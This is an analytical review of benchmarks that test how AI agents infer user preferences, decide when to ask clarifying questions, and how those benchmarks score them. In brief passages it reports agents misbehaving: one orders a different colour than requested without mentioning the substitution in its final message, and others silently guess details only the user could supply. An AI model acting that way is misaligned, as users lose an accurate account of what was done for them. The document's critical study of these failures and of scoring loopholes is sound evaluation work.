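A good assistant doesn't ask about every missing detail, because it can infer some of them. "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant, the time and the number of people. The user's past reservations show which restaurant is the usual one, so asking would waste the user's time. But those reservations don't show when the user wants to eat tomorrow or how many people are coming.

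*iPrefBench*, published in October 2026, uses this request to distinguish two kinds of missing detail. A detail is *inferable* if consistent evidence in the user's history determines it, and *ask-only* if only the user can supply it. The benchmark labels every missing detail as one or the other, so asking about the restaurant counts as unnecessary and silently guessing the time counts as a failure to ask.

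### One user and 3,051 past events

The 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps, including ones for restaurant bookings, groceries, flights and banking. The phone belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery. The agent gets a dated log of 3,051 past events, including orders, messages and workouts, and can ask a simulated Jordan questions. The average task depends on 1.98 inferable details and 0.89 ask-only ones, and 76 of the tasks have at least one ask-only detail. In 35 tasks the evidence comes from a different app, such as when Jordan's restaurant reviews show what kind of place to book.

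In one task, Jordan says a friend paid for both of their tickets to a show and tells the agent to send the friend Jordan's share. The log doesn't show who the friend was or what the tickets cost. An agent that asks about both learns that it should send $85 to Theo Nguyen.

Coding agents drafted the tasks and human reviewers revised them. When the evidence in the log for an inferable detail was weak or mixed, the reviewers changed the log until it supported a clear answer. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases where it is hardest to choose between inferring and asking. For example, if someone eats at two restaurants about equally often, neither is obviously their usual one, and an assistant could reasonably ask which they mean.

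A model judge grades each task against a rubric of action and personalization criteria. Action criteria cover what the agent did, such as making a reservation at all. Personalization criteria cover choices that depend on Jordan, such as the restaurant, time and party size. A task counts as a success only if the agent meets every criterion. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Agent | Whole tasks | Actions | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
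|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

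Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got 47.7% of the tasks entirely right. All seven agents did worse on details they could get only by asking the user than on details they could infer.

### Counting questions in two ways

Recall and precision in *iPrefBench* cover only the ask-only details:

recall = Σ|Eₜ| / Σ|Uₜ|

precision = Σ|Eₜ| / Σ|Qₜ|

Here Uₜ is the set of ask-only details in task t, Eₜ is the subset the agent asked about, and Qₜ is the list of all the agent's requests for information, including repeats. The sums run over all 130 tasks.

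The published percentages are consistent with a total of 113 details that an agent could learn only by asking. Both agents failed to ask for a needed detail more often than they made an unnecessary request. Claude Opus 5 made 76 requests, which covered 50 of the details, so it made 26 unnecessary requests and missed 63 details. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 17 requests, which covered 12 details, so it made 5 unnecessary requests and missed 101 details.

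HiL-Bench also reports precision, but calculates it differently from iPrefBench. Suppose a task hides five details, and an agent asks three questions about one of them and one question about another. Its recall is 2/5 in both benchmarks. HiL-Bench counts every question that targets a hidden detail, which gives a precision of 4/4, while iPrefBench counts each detail once, which gives 2/4. Ask-F1 would be 57% with the first figure and 44% with the second. Agents seldom repeated a successful question in HiL-Bench, so its published scores would probably change little under iPrefBench's method, but the difference would matter for an agent that keeps rephrasing the same question.

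### Ask-only details that agents got right without asking

Every agent in the table got a larger share of ask-only details right than it asked about. Kimi K3, for example, got 39.3% right and asked about 15.9%.

Part of this gap can come from averaging. Recall pools the details from all tasks, whereas the score for ask-only details is an average over tasks. Suppose one task has a single ask-only detail and another has three. An agent that asks about the single detail and gets the other three wrong has a recall of 25%, but its average score is 50% because it scores 100% on the first task and 0% on the second.

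Averaging can't account for all of Kimi K3's gap, though. Its recall corresponds to 18 details, so even if each were the only ask-only detail in its task, the answers could have earned full marks on only 18 of the 76 tasks, or 23.7%. Apart from any grading errors, the remaining 15.6 points must come from details that Kimi K3 got right without asking. The same calculation leaves at least 3 to 5 points unexplained for Claude Sonnet 5 and the two Gemini models. For the other three agents, averaging alone could explain the gap.

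An agent can get an ask-only detail right without asking for it. The reviewers chose hidden values that differ from the app's pre-filled ones, but only "when possible", so an agent that accepts the pre-filled party size will sometimes be correct. A guess based on past behaviour can also turn out right. In one of the 89 exchanges that the researchers checked, the simulated user supplied a reservation time that the agent hadn't asked for. The score for ask-only details therefore overstates how often agents realise that they need to ask, and recall is the better measure.

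### When the history misleads

People don't always want what they wanted before, and 34 of the tasks test this. In 11 of them, the instruction contradicts the history, as when a user who normally takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one for a special trip. In 10, the user's preference has changed. One user, Jordan, used to run in the morning but switched to cycling over the past month. When Jordan asked one agent to record the usual morning workout, the agent found many older runs in the log and started recording a run.

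In the other 13 tasks, the preferred option is unavailable. In one, Jordan wants to reorder a cream-coloured tumbler that is out of stock and would accept it in black. One agent ordered it in pink ("Rose Quartz") and didn't mention the change in its final message. In another task, an agent looking for a steak that the shop no longer had ran ten different searches, and its cart was still empty when it had used all 50 of its steps.

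When the instruction or the preference had changed, agents made worse personal choices than usual but carried out the actions about as well. When the preferred option was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual. An empty search result is easier to notice than a recent switch from running to cycling recorded in a long log. The size of these differences is uncertain because there were only 10 to 13 tasks of each kind.

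The researchers also read the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and found at least one personalization error in 89% of Sonnet's and 84% of Qwen's. Some agents never noticed that there was a choice to make. One was asked to book a round trip but given no dates, and it kept the dates the app had filled in. Others noticed the gap and guessed. When Jordan wanted a ride "with friends", an agent assumed a group of at most four, but there were five.

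At least one of the errors is debatable. Jordan asks for a table at a nice Japanese restaurant, and the agent loses a mark for not choosing bar seating, which Jordan usually picks at that kind of place. But the past bookings printed with the example were all for two people, and this dinner is for three. Jordan may well prefer a table for a larger group.

More history also makes agents less likely to ask. With no log, Qwen3.8-27B got about 35% of the inferable details right and had a recall of 33.6% on details it could only get by asking. Giving it the 50 events most relevant to the task raised the inferable score to 63%. The full log did not raise that score further, and recall on the ask-only details fell to 21.2%. Qwen's written reasoning often included the option of asking, followed by an argument for guessing from past behaviour.

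### Telling the agent to ask first

*iPrefBench* also tests a simple remedy. Before using the phone, the agent reads the request and the log, lists the details it can't determine from the log, and asks about each.

| Agent | Asks before starting | Whole tasks | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 39.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
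| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 53.8 | 73.9 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 26.2 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 35.4 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 60.9 |

With the extra phase, Claude Sonnet 5 completed more tasks than Claude Opus 5 did without it, but it asked many more questions. Judging by the percentages, Sonnet's requests rose from 48 to 226. The 178 extra requests covered only 67 more of the ask-only details, so well over half of them were unnecessary. They raised completed tasks from 51 to 70, or about nine extra requests for each extra success. Qwen needed about eight. Many people would accept that rate when booking a flight but not when ordering groceries.

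The phase also changed which details Sonnet got wrong. It now got a larger share of the ask-only details right than of the inferable ones, so reading the log better would help more than asking further questions of this kind.

### Answers in the files

An assistant can also infer a missing detail from the files and records it is working with, rather than from the user's past behaviour. For *The Tool Decathlon* (Toolathlon), Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 tasks across 32 applications. They call the instructions fuzzy, meaning that the instructions leave things out but the existing files and records determine what the user means.

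In one task, the user tells the agent to update the candidate information on a personnel page from a set of resumes, with a special rule for applicants whose position is closed. The request doesn't specify how to format the entries or where to find out which positions are open. The agent can infer the format from the existing entries and find the status of each position elsewhere in the same workspace. The user could answer both questions, but asking them would leave the user doing part of the agent's work.

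A program can grade these tasks because the files support only one reading of each request. Personal history is rarely that conclusive, since Jordan may want a different restaurant tomorrow even after booking the same one twenty times. The best model in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. That score is out of date, and it doesn't show how often agents misread the request, because the tasks take around 20 turns of tool use and an agent can fail for many other reasons.

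### Changing preferences and hidden profiles

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers many more users than iPrefBench. It has 56 fictional users with over 2,000 preferences between them, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. The agent does a series of tasks for each user, involving deliveries, local services or travel. Between tasks, it sees new conversations and activity, in which preferences can appear, change or lapse. It either reads the whole history or relies on a memory that it updates as it goes.

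Some tasks also depend on a fact that the history can't contain. For example, if a user likes to sit outside when eating alone but inside with colleagues, an agent that has learned this preference still has to find out who is coming. The Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks, compared with 46.0% on personalization tasks. The 46.0% matches their average in the main results, which presumably include the harder tasks, so the gap could be wider.

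When Chen and colleagues gave the models the user's true preferences, scores rose only to 51.2% for Claude and 52.7% for DeepSeek. They conclude that agents struggle both to discover preferences and to apply them. This is probably right, since agents often chose the most popular or highest-rated item even when the history suggested a different one. But some of the remaining failures may have occurred because the agent still had to find out facts that aren't preferences, such as who is coming to dinner.

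*KnowU-Bench*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), is closer to iPrefBench in design. It runs on a simulated Android phone with four users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The agent sees a log of each user's past actions, while the simulated user has a written profile that the agent can't read. Of its 192 tasks, 86 are vague requests, such as to order lunch. Another 64 have no request, and the agent must decide from the time, the place and the user's routine whether to act, propose something or do nothing.

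For the vague requests, the benchmark combines the result and the number of questions in one score:

interaction efficiency = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ / max(cᵢ, 1)

where N is the number of tasks, Sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and cᵢ is the number of questions the agent asked. The first question is free. After that, the penalty is severe. An agent that asks two questions and gets everything right scores 1/2, the same as one that asks nothing and gets half of the task right. Since many requests lack two or more details, the formula can reward an agent for leaving one of them to chance.

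Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, succeeding on 44.2% of the vague requests while asking an average of 0.4 questions per task. Chen, Lu and colleagues sorted its failures by cause, and their percentages are consistent with 48 failures. They attributed 32 to too little clarification, 13 to meeting only some of the user's preferences, and only one to identifying the wrong preference. Elsewhere they argue that the main problem is how agents use the answers, because a model that asked questions roughly twice as often did worse. But the causes of Sonnet's own failures are better evidence about Sonnet than a comparison with a different model.

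Neither VitaBench 2.0 nor KnowU-Bench labels each missing detail by whether the agent can infer it or has to ask for it. Without these labels, when an agent fails to ask, the scores don't show whether it overlooked evidence in the log or needed to ask the user. The benchmarks also can't count unnecessary questions. iPrefBench can, but it covers only one user, Jordan, so its results may depend partly on Jordan's habits.

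### The real goal behind a mistaken request

An assistant may also need to infer why the user is asking. Wiggers (2026), introducing XYBench for the research institute Ai2, gives the example of someone who asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes. The frosting slides because the cupcakes are still warm. The request isn't missing any details, and a recipe for thicker frosting would answer it, but the user would be better off letting the cupcakes cool. Programmers call this an XY problem, in which the user wants X, assumes Y is the way to get it, and asks only about Y.

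Here the assistant needs to know about frosting, and knowing more about the person wouldn't help much. Inferring a different goal also carries a different risk from inferring the usual restaurant, because it sets aside something the user asked for instead of filling a gap they left open.

*XYBench* (Yerukola et al., 2026) contains 8,115 such questions. Of these, 1,557 come from threads on the programming forum Stack Overflow in which someone replying mentioned an XY problem, and a language model wrote 6,272 from how-to articles. For each question, the benchmark records both what the user asked for and what they were trying to achieve. A complete reply answers the question, explains why the chosen method doesn't suit the goal, and offers a better one. For example, if someone asks how to extract data from an XML file with regular expressions (patterns for matching text), the reply should also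 explain that these patterns break on nested tags and suggest a tool made for XML.

On the Stack Overflow questions, the five models tested included a solution to the real goal in 59% to 71% of their answers, but only 35% to 41% focused on it, compared with 55% of the top-rated human answers. When the models had to choose between two ready-made answers, they picked the one aimed at the real goal in 71% to 84% of cases. Yerukola and colleagues take this as evidence that models can recognise the better answer but don't write it. When the question also asked the model to correct any misconceptions, the share of misconceptions it identified rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, but the focus of its answers hardly changed.

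The choice between ready-made answers is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. While building the benchmark, the researchers had GPT-5 compare the two types of answer and removed questions where answering the literal request was enough. At least one language model therefore already preferred the answer aimed at the real goal for each remaining question. The labels are also imperfect: in the samples checked, all five items were correct for 84.0% of Stack Overflow questions but only 68.5% of questions written from how-to articles.

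Every question in the benchmark rests on a misconception, so an assistant that always redirected the user would do well, just as a program that always asks does well on IN3. But some people who ask about regular expressions have a good reason to use them, such as being unable to install anything else. A written answer can cover both cases by answering the question and then suggesting the alternative. An agent that acts for the user may have to pick one, and it should generally ask before replacing the user's plan with its own.

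### When a default is good enough

An assistant can infer many missing details without asking the user or knowing their individual preferences. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* gives the example of an agent that is told to get coffee and buys a coffee plantation, or orders a cup for delivery in three weeks. People don't add "one cup, today" when they ask for coffee, and an assistant that asked about it would be tiresome. It doesn't need the user's purchase history either, because nearly everyone who makes this request means one cup, today.

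A default makes sense when it is likely to be right and a mistake is easy to fix. Let p be the chance that the default is wrong, C the cost of correcting it, and q the cost of answering a question. Asking is worthwhile if

p · C > q

Suppose a question takes the user 15 seconds to answer, and changing a restaurant booking takes three minutes. The agent should then ask when the chance that its default is wrong is above 15/180, or about 8%. If the detail is the date of a non-refundable flight and a mistake would take the user three hours of phone calls to fix, the threshold drops to 15/10,800, or about 0.14%. These numbers are invented, and an agent would have to estimate the time to answer, the time to fix a mistake, and the chance of making one. But the example shows why an agent can reasonably assume a table for two and still ask about the date of a flight.

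A default can also be safer than a guess about the person. If the log contains one order of oat milk, ordinary milk might still be the better choice for a guest's coffee. But strong evidence of a preference should override the default. The most popular restaurant is a sensible choice for a stranger, but agents in VitaBench 2.0 kept making the mistake of choosing it for users whose history showed a clear dislike of that kind of food.

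The benchmarks are weak tests of how well agents choose defaults. HiL-Bench excludes missing details that a common default would fill, and the reviewers of *iPrefBench* picked hidden values that differ from the app's defaults where they could. For example, Jordan's Japanese dinner is for three people at 7:30, while the app's default is a table for two. Both decisions make it easier to tell whether an agent asked, but they also make defaults look worse than they are in ordinary use, where users often want a table for two.

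An agent can reduce the risk by showing the user what it has assumed. For example, it can ask, "I'm about to book your usual place for two at 7:30. Is that right?", and the user can answer in one word if the guess is good. In iPrefBench, asking about the party size and the time would count as useful requests, but asking the user to confirm the restaurant would lower the agent's precision because the answer is already in the log. That penalty is fair for a dinner that the user can cancel, but most people would rather confirm an obvious detail of a non-refundable purchase than pay for a wrong inference.

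## Covering every preference in the final result

However an assistant learns a user's preferences, its final result still has to satisfy them. Benchmarks use "coverage" and similar words for three different measurements: how many preferences the assistant drew out, how many it repeated back, and how many the final result satisfies.

A parent who asks an assistant to book a rental car for Friday may want an automatic gearbox, a child seat and free cancellation. The assistant can meet any one of these preferences and miss the others.

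| What the assistant does | Drawn out | Repeated back | Respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about all three, confirms "a car for Friday", and books a non-refundable manual with no child seat | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Asks only about the gearbox, confirms "an automatic", and books the same manual | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Asks nothing and books the most popular car, which happens to suit | 0 of 3 | Nothing to repeat | 3 of 3 |

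IN3's summary coverage belongs in the "repeated back" column. The parent cares most about the last column, but the third assistant's result there was due to luck and shouldn't be expected again.

People on group trips compromise, so *GroupTravelBench* (2026) stores three lists for each traveler: what they really prefer, what the agent believes they prefer, and what they have accepted after compromising. If someone who wanted a sea view has agreed to do without one, choosing a hotel with no sea view still respects their preferences.

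### Indirect hints and 18 options

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores the agent's final choice. The agent helps a traveler simulated by GPT-4o choose flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars or restaurants. The benchmark draws on 82 preferences, such as a direct flight or a king-size bed, and each trip combines several of them. In "Travel-223", for example, the traveler needs three bookings and has two preferences for the first, two for the second and three for the third.

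The traveler starts by giving only the outline of the trip and never states a preference outright. Someone who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule and a dislike of long transit times. To get a hint like this, the agent has to ask about something specific. "What exact model of the car do you like?" counts as specific, but "Do you have any preferences for the car?" gets a reply that the question is too vague. If the agent goes three turns without a good question, the traveler volunteers a preference at random.

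A valid search returns 18 options for a booking. Three are correct because they satisfy every preference, and the cheapest of these is the best option. Ten are wrong because they break at least one preference. The other five are noise, such as a flight from New York to San Francisco that takes 1,000 hours. The best option scores 1.0, the other two correct options score 0.8, and everything else scores 0, including a hotel that meets three of four preferences. The trip's score is the average over its bookings.

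The paper's text gives 417 test cases, but its table gives 471. The table is probably right, since its three difficulty levels (118, 201 and 152 cases) add up to 471 and a later paper by the same group also lists 471.

Qian and colleagues tested each model in two settings. In the single-choice setting, the agent names one option per booking. In the multi-choice setting, it can name several, and only the highest-scoring one counts. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

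| Model | Score, single choice | Preferences drawn out | Score, multi-choice | Preferences drawn out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 27.3% | 0.710 | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 29.7% | 0.673 | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.307 | 34.3% | 0.612 | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.210 | 31.8% | 0.391 | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.206 | 22.0% | 0.411 | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.198 | 23.3% | 0.372 | 31.7% |
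| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 14.0% | 0.311 | 15.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the most preferences in both settings, but GPT-4o scored higher in both. Although these models are old, the results show that drawing out more preferences doesn't always mean respecting more of them.

According to the paper's abstract, answers fully matched the user's wishes only 20% of the time. This figure seems to be for individual bookings, since the eleven models chose a correct option for 22% of bookings on average. The share of trips with every booking correct would be lower.

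### What a longer list does to the score

GPT-4o's multi-choice score was more than double its single-choice score, although it drew out barely half as many preferences. This is possible because the scoring rule doesn't penalize wrong options. An agent that listed all 18 options for every booking would score 1.0 without asking the traveler any questions.

Much shorter lists help too. Suppose an agent discards the five noise options and picks at random from the other 13. With one pick, it has a 3/13 (23%) chance of a correct option and an expected score of (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8)/13 = 0.20. With four picks, its chance of including at least one correct option is

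1 − (10 × 9 × 8 × 7)/(13 × 12 × 11 × 10) = 71%

GPT-4o included a correct option for 72.5% of bookings. An agent that knew nothing about the traveler could have done almost as well by listing four options, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4o was guessing. When GPT-4o's answer included a correct option, it also included the best one 90% of the time, compared with 57% in the single-choice setting, a difference that long lists would produce. Qian and colleagues also attribute the higher scores more to guessing and brute force than to a better understanding of the user.

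A short list can still be useful to a traveler, who may prefer to choose among three hotels. A fairer test would limit the length of the list or deduct points for wrong options. UserBench has a setting for this penalty, but it is zero by default.

On the single-choice results, five of the eleven models scored below the 0.20 expected from guessing, and three others were within 0.01 of it. These models weren't simply picking at random. When Qian and colleagues cut the wrong options from ten to five, a random picker's expected score would have risen from 0.20 to 0.33, but Qwen3-32B improved only from 0.210 to 0.241, and Qwen3-14B got slightly worse. Something else must have held them back, perhaps failed searches, unfinished bookings or a few especially tempting wrong options.

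### The same trips in later papers

Researchers have since used UserBench's trips to train small models. Qian and colleagues included them in UserRL, where a trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.573 and GPT-4o scored 0.364. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model when the user's reply changed what the model was likely to do next. Huang and colleagues reported the highest score among these papers with CLEAT, which trains an agent on the difference that asking makes. The table compares results for the same models across papers.

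| Model | UserBench, single choice | UserRL | InfoPO | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.166 | 0.098 | 0.596 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | – | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3-4B, UserRL training | – | 0.509 | 0.538 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, InfoPO training | – | – | 0.589 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-4B, CLEAT training | – | – | – | 0.637 |

GPT-4o-mini scored six times as high in *InfoPO* as in *UserRL*, and beat the newer Gemini 3 Flash (0.574) and GPT-4.1 (0.554). Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o played the simulated traveler in *UserRL*, while GPT-4o-mini played it in *InfoPO*. The InfoPO method scored 0.589 in its own paper and 0.354 when Huang and colleagues reran it, although the untrained model scored about the same in both papers. The figures are therefore comparable only within a column. In its column, CLEAT led the next best method, ordinary training on demonstrations, by 13.2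 percentage points.

Qian and colleagues write that models did substantially worse in *UserRL* than in the original benchmark. For GPT-4o, this is true only when compared with its original multi-choice score, since its *UserRL* score of 0.364 is slightly higher than its original single-choice score of 0.329.

Newer benchmarks have also changed the task. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes only one option that satisfies every preference and distinguishes hard preferences from soft ones. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the traveler reveals preferences in natural conversation and, in five added tasks, can revise a requirement partway through. According to the paper, its scores do not reproduce UserBench's leaderboard.

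### Weighted preferences in PrefDisco

Some preferences are yes-or-no, such as wanting a king-size bed, while others are a matter of degree, such as how technical an explanation should be. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) measures the second kind. It takes problems with a right answer from ten existing benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and tests whether a model can fit its explanation to the person asking.

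They used language models to create 100 fictional people with different personalities and expertise. For each pairing of a person and a problem, they selected a few relevant attributes from a set of 20 to 25, such as the amount of jargon or the use of analogies. The resulting profile is *sparse* because most attributes don't matter to that person for that problem. The selection changes with the problem, because someone who wants precise terminology while studying for a medical exam may want plain language when ill.

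Each attribute in the profile has a preferred value v, a weight w that shows how much it matters, and a rubric for grading a reply from 1 to 5. The weights add up to 1. The alignment score of a reply r is

PrefAlign = Σ wⱼ · gⱼ(r, vⱼ)

where gⱼ is the grade for attribute j. Suppose a patient gives empathy a weight of 0.6, plain language 0.3 and brevity 0.1. A reply that earns grades of 5, 2 and 1 scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. It is warm, long and hard to understand, but it still gets 74% of the maximum.

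It is uncertain how well the profiles reflect what people would care about. To check the selection of attributes, three annotators judged 20 scenarios, each with ten attributes marked relevant and ten marked irrelevant. Li and colleagues report moderate agreement between the annotators, and that the markings matched the majority vote 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

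In the main test, the model has up to five turns to question a simulated user, who answers only what the model asks. Li and colleagues compare the resulting reply with one written without any personal information and one written with the user's full profile. They tested 21 models on ten sets of problems. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29.0%), replies written after asking questions fit the user worse on average than replies written without personal information.

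Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to match the user's preferences better (a correlation of 0.445). But when the researchers made models ask a fixed number of questions, the match improved on social reasoning and worsened on mathematics and science.

Personalization also reduced accuracy. Models answered 65.2% of the problems correctly with no personal information, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking questions. Most of the loss occurred even when models had the full profile from the start, so the conversation can't be the main cause. Li and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems leaves models with a narrow set of solution methods that fail when a user needs a different approach, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

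### The percentage of oracle

An alignment score of 3.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what the model could have achieved. *PrefDisco* therefore places each score on a scale between the generic reply and the *oracle*, which is the reply written with the full profile. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, call the result the percentage of oracle:

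% of oracle = 100 × (S − S_generic) / (S_oracle − S_generic)

If the generic reply scores 2.8 and the oracle 4.3, a personalized reply that scores 4.0 gets 100 × 1.2/1.5 = 80%. A reply that scores 2.5 gets −20%, so the user would have been better off with the generic one. In *PrefDisco*, the results ranged from −50.4% to 40.3%, so no model closed even half the gap between its generic and oracle scores on any set of problems.

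The percentage is unstable when the oracle scores barely higher than the generic reply. If the oracle scores 3.8 and the generic reply 3.6, a personalized reply that scores 3.5 gets −50%, although it is only 0.1 points below the generic one. The percentage can also be misleadingly high for a model that makes poor use of preferences. Suppose two models both score 3.0 with a generic reply. The first has an oracle score of 4.5 and reaches 3.9 by asking, which is 60%. The second has an oracle score of 3.4 and reaches 3.3, which is 75% even though its reply is worse.

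Bose and colleagues avoid this second problem by having GPT-4.1 write the final reply for every method they compare. They tested on four of PrefDisco's problem sets. Each problem had 15 possible criteria, and each user cared about only two to four of them on average. Their method, CAPE, learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, if a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE raises its estimate that the user wants formal definitions and asks about those next.

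| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask good questions | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average user's preferences | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

The most surprising result in the table is that the average-user method, which asks no questions and assumes that everyone has the average preferences, reaches 72% to 82% of oracle. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that an assistant has discovered three-quarters of what a particular user wants. With five questions, CAPE scored only 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the average-user method.

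The table shows that an informed average is a strong competitor, although Bose and colleagues may well be right that one-size-fits-all approaches fail users who differ from the average. The average would also be a better zero point than the generic reply. CAPE closed 16% to 29% of the gap between the average and the oracle. A practical drawback of using the average is that somebody must first collect complete profiles from other users.

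### Meeting all of the preferences or most of them

PrefDisco gives partial credit for each preference, while UserBench rejects any booking that breaks one. The two approaches can make the same assistant look very different. If an assistant meets each of five preferences 90% of the time, it averages 90% with partial credit. If the failures are independent, it meets all five only

0.9⁵ = 59%

of the time. To meet all five 90% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 98% of the time.

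Failures often occur together, because an agent that misreads a request may get everything wrong at once. If an agent meets each of five preferences 90% of the time, the share of tasks with all five met could be as high as 90%, if the failures always coincide, or as low as 50%, if they never do. Partial credit would be 90% in every case, so a benchmark that reports only partial credit doesn't show how many users got exactly what they wanted.

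All-or-nothing scores also fall as the number of preferences grows, even if the assistant handles each one equally well. Qian and colleagues found that UserBench scores dropped when they added preferences to a booking and rose when they spread the same number over more bookings. They conclude that several preferences at once overload the models. They may be right, but the scoring rule would produce some of this pattern anyway, because each added preference is one more the assistant can miss, and a single miss gives the booking a zero.

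Whether a benchmark should require every preference or give partial credit depends on the preference. A restaurant that is cheap, quiet and close to home is no use if it can't cater for a guest's nut allergy, yet partial credit would give it three-quarters of the marks. But an explanation with one analogy too few is still useful. A benchmark could divide preferences into hard and soft, as *AcCoRD* does, then require all the hard ones and give partial credit for the soft ones.

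The same choice arises in scoring what an assistant finds out. On AskBench, a set of questions with missing information or false premises, Huang and colleagues count a task as covered only if the agent resolved every required point. CLEAT covered 34.9% of the tasks with missing information but answered 48.4% correctly, so on at least 13.5% of them it gave the right answer without resolving every point. On tasks with false premises, it covered 51.5% and answered 61.3% correctly.

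### Preferences from earlier in a long conversation

PrefEval, the benchmark in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), tests whether an assistant still follows a user's preference when unrelated conversation separates it from the request it affects. A model judge checks each reply for four types of error, and the reply passes only if it has none. One type is inventing a preference the user never expressed and breaking the real one as a result. The benchmark also has a multiple-choice version. PrefEval's leaderboard compares models on restaurant requests after 10 turns and after 300.

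*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) compares preferences that users state directly with those they mention in passing, show through writing style, or reveal in feedback on an experience. It also tests simple aids, such as adding a sentence that reminds the model to review past preferences.

*HorizonBench* (2026) tests preferences that change during a long history, and compares changes the user states with changes the user only implies. Stating the change raised accuracy from 27% to 49% in one set of results and from 58% to 69% in another. Even then, 24.5% of all answers in the first set and 17.0% in the second used the earlier preference. Paraphrasing the statement lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points in both sets, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the exact wording.

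These tests give a model credit for following a preference, but a good assistant should sometimes set one aside. Someone who likes brief replies may still need a full account of a drug's side effects. *PairPref* (2026) pairs two situations that share a preference and a request, but the preference should guide the reply in only one of them. The model chooses from four replies: one follows the preference, one departs from it and acknowledges doing so, one departs without acknowledgement, and one answers an unrelated task.

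This design distinguishes acting on a preference from only mentioning it. A simple check for the preference in the reply could confuse the two. *BenchPreS* (2026) makes a related distinction by using one prompt to have a model judge decide whether a message follows a preference and another to have it rate, from 1 to 5, how well the message achieves its purpose.

### Preferences about the conversation itself

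Some preferences concern how the assistant works with the user. One person wants to approve every step, while another finds this exhausting and wants to give all the information at the start. One of them could be annoyed even if both got the same result.

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 such attributes, including how often the agent asks for confirmation and how it handles errors. Each has two or three settings, for a total of 31. The simulated user has one of these settings and reveals it only through behaviour. The researchers turned actions such as asking for confirmation into tools that the agent must call, so that a judge can compare the agent's calls with those expected for that user.

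Four models attempted 283 tasks, once with generic instructions and once with a sample of past conversation and instructions to infer the user's preferences from it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for following the user's interaction preferences rose from 3.28 to 3.88, an increase of 18.5%. Gemini 3 Flash gained a full point, while Kimi K2 gained only 0.14. The models also used their tools more accurately, whereas accuracy fell in *PrefDisco*. Tool accuracy may not have suffered here because a model can confirm with the user more or less often without solving the task differently.

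The gain can't be attributed to the past conversation alone, because the instructions changed as well. The four models were also the judges, so each helped grade its own work. Single judges were unreliable (0.49 for this score, where 1 is perfect), but the average of all four had a reliability of 0.80. Five volunteers who rated 20 conversations broadly agreed with the judges (correlation of 0.75).

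In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use an all-or-nothing score for 20 interaction preferences. GPT-5 followed the user's preference in 13.0% of the scored runs on software tasks and 71.4% on research tasks. The score covers only runs in which the agent asked at least one question. One of the preferences is to be asked nothing, so for that preference the score counts only runs that violate it.

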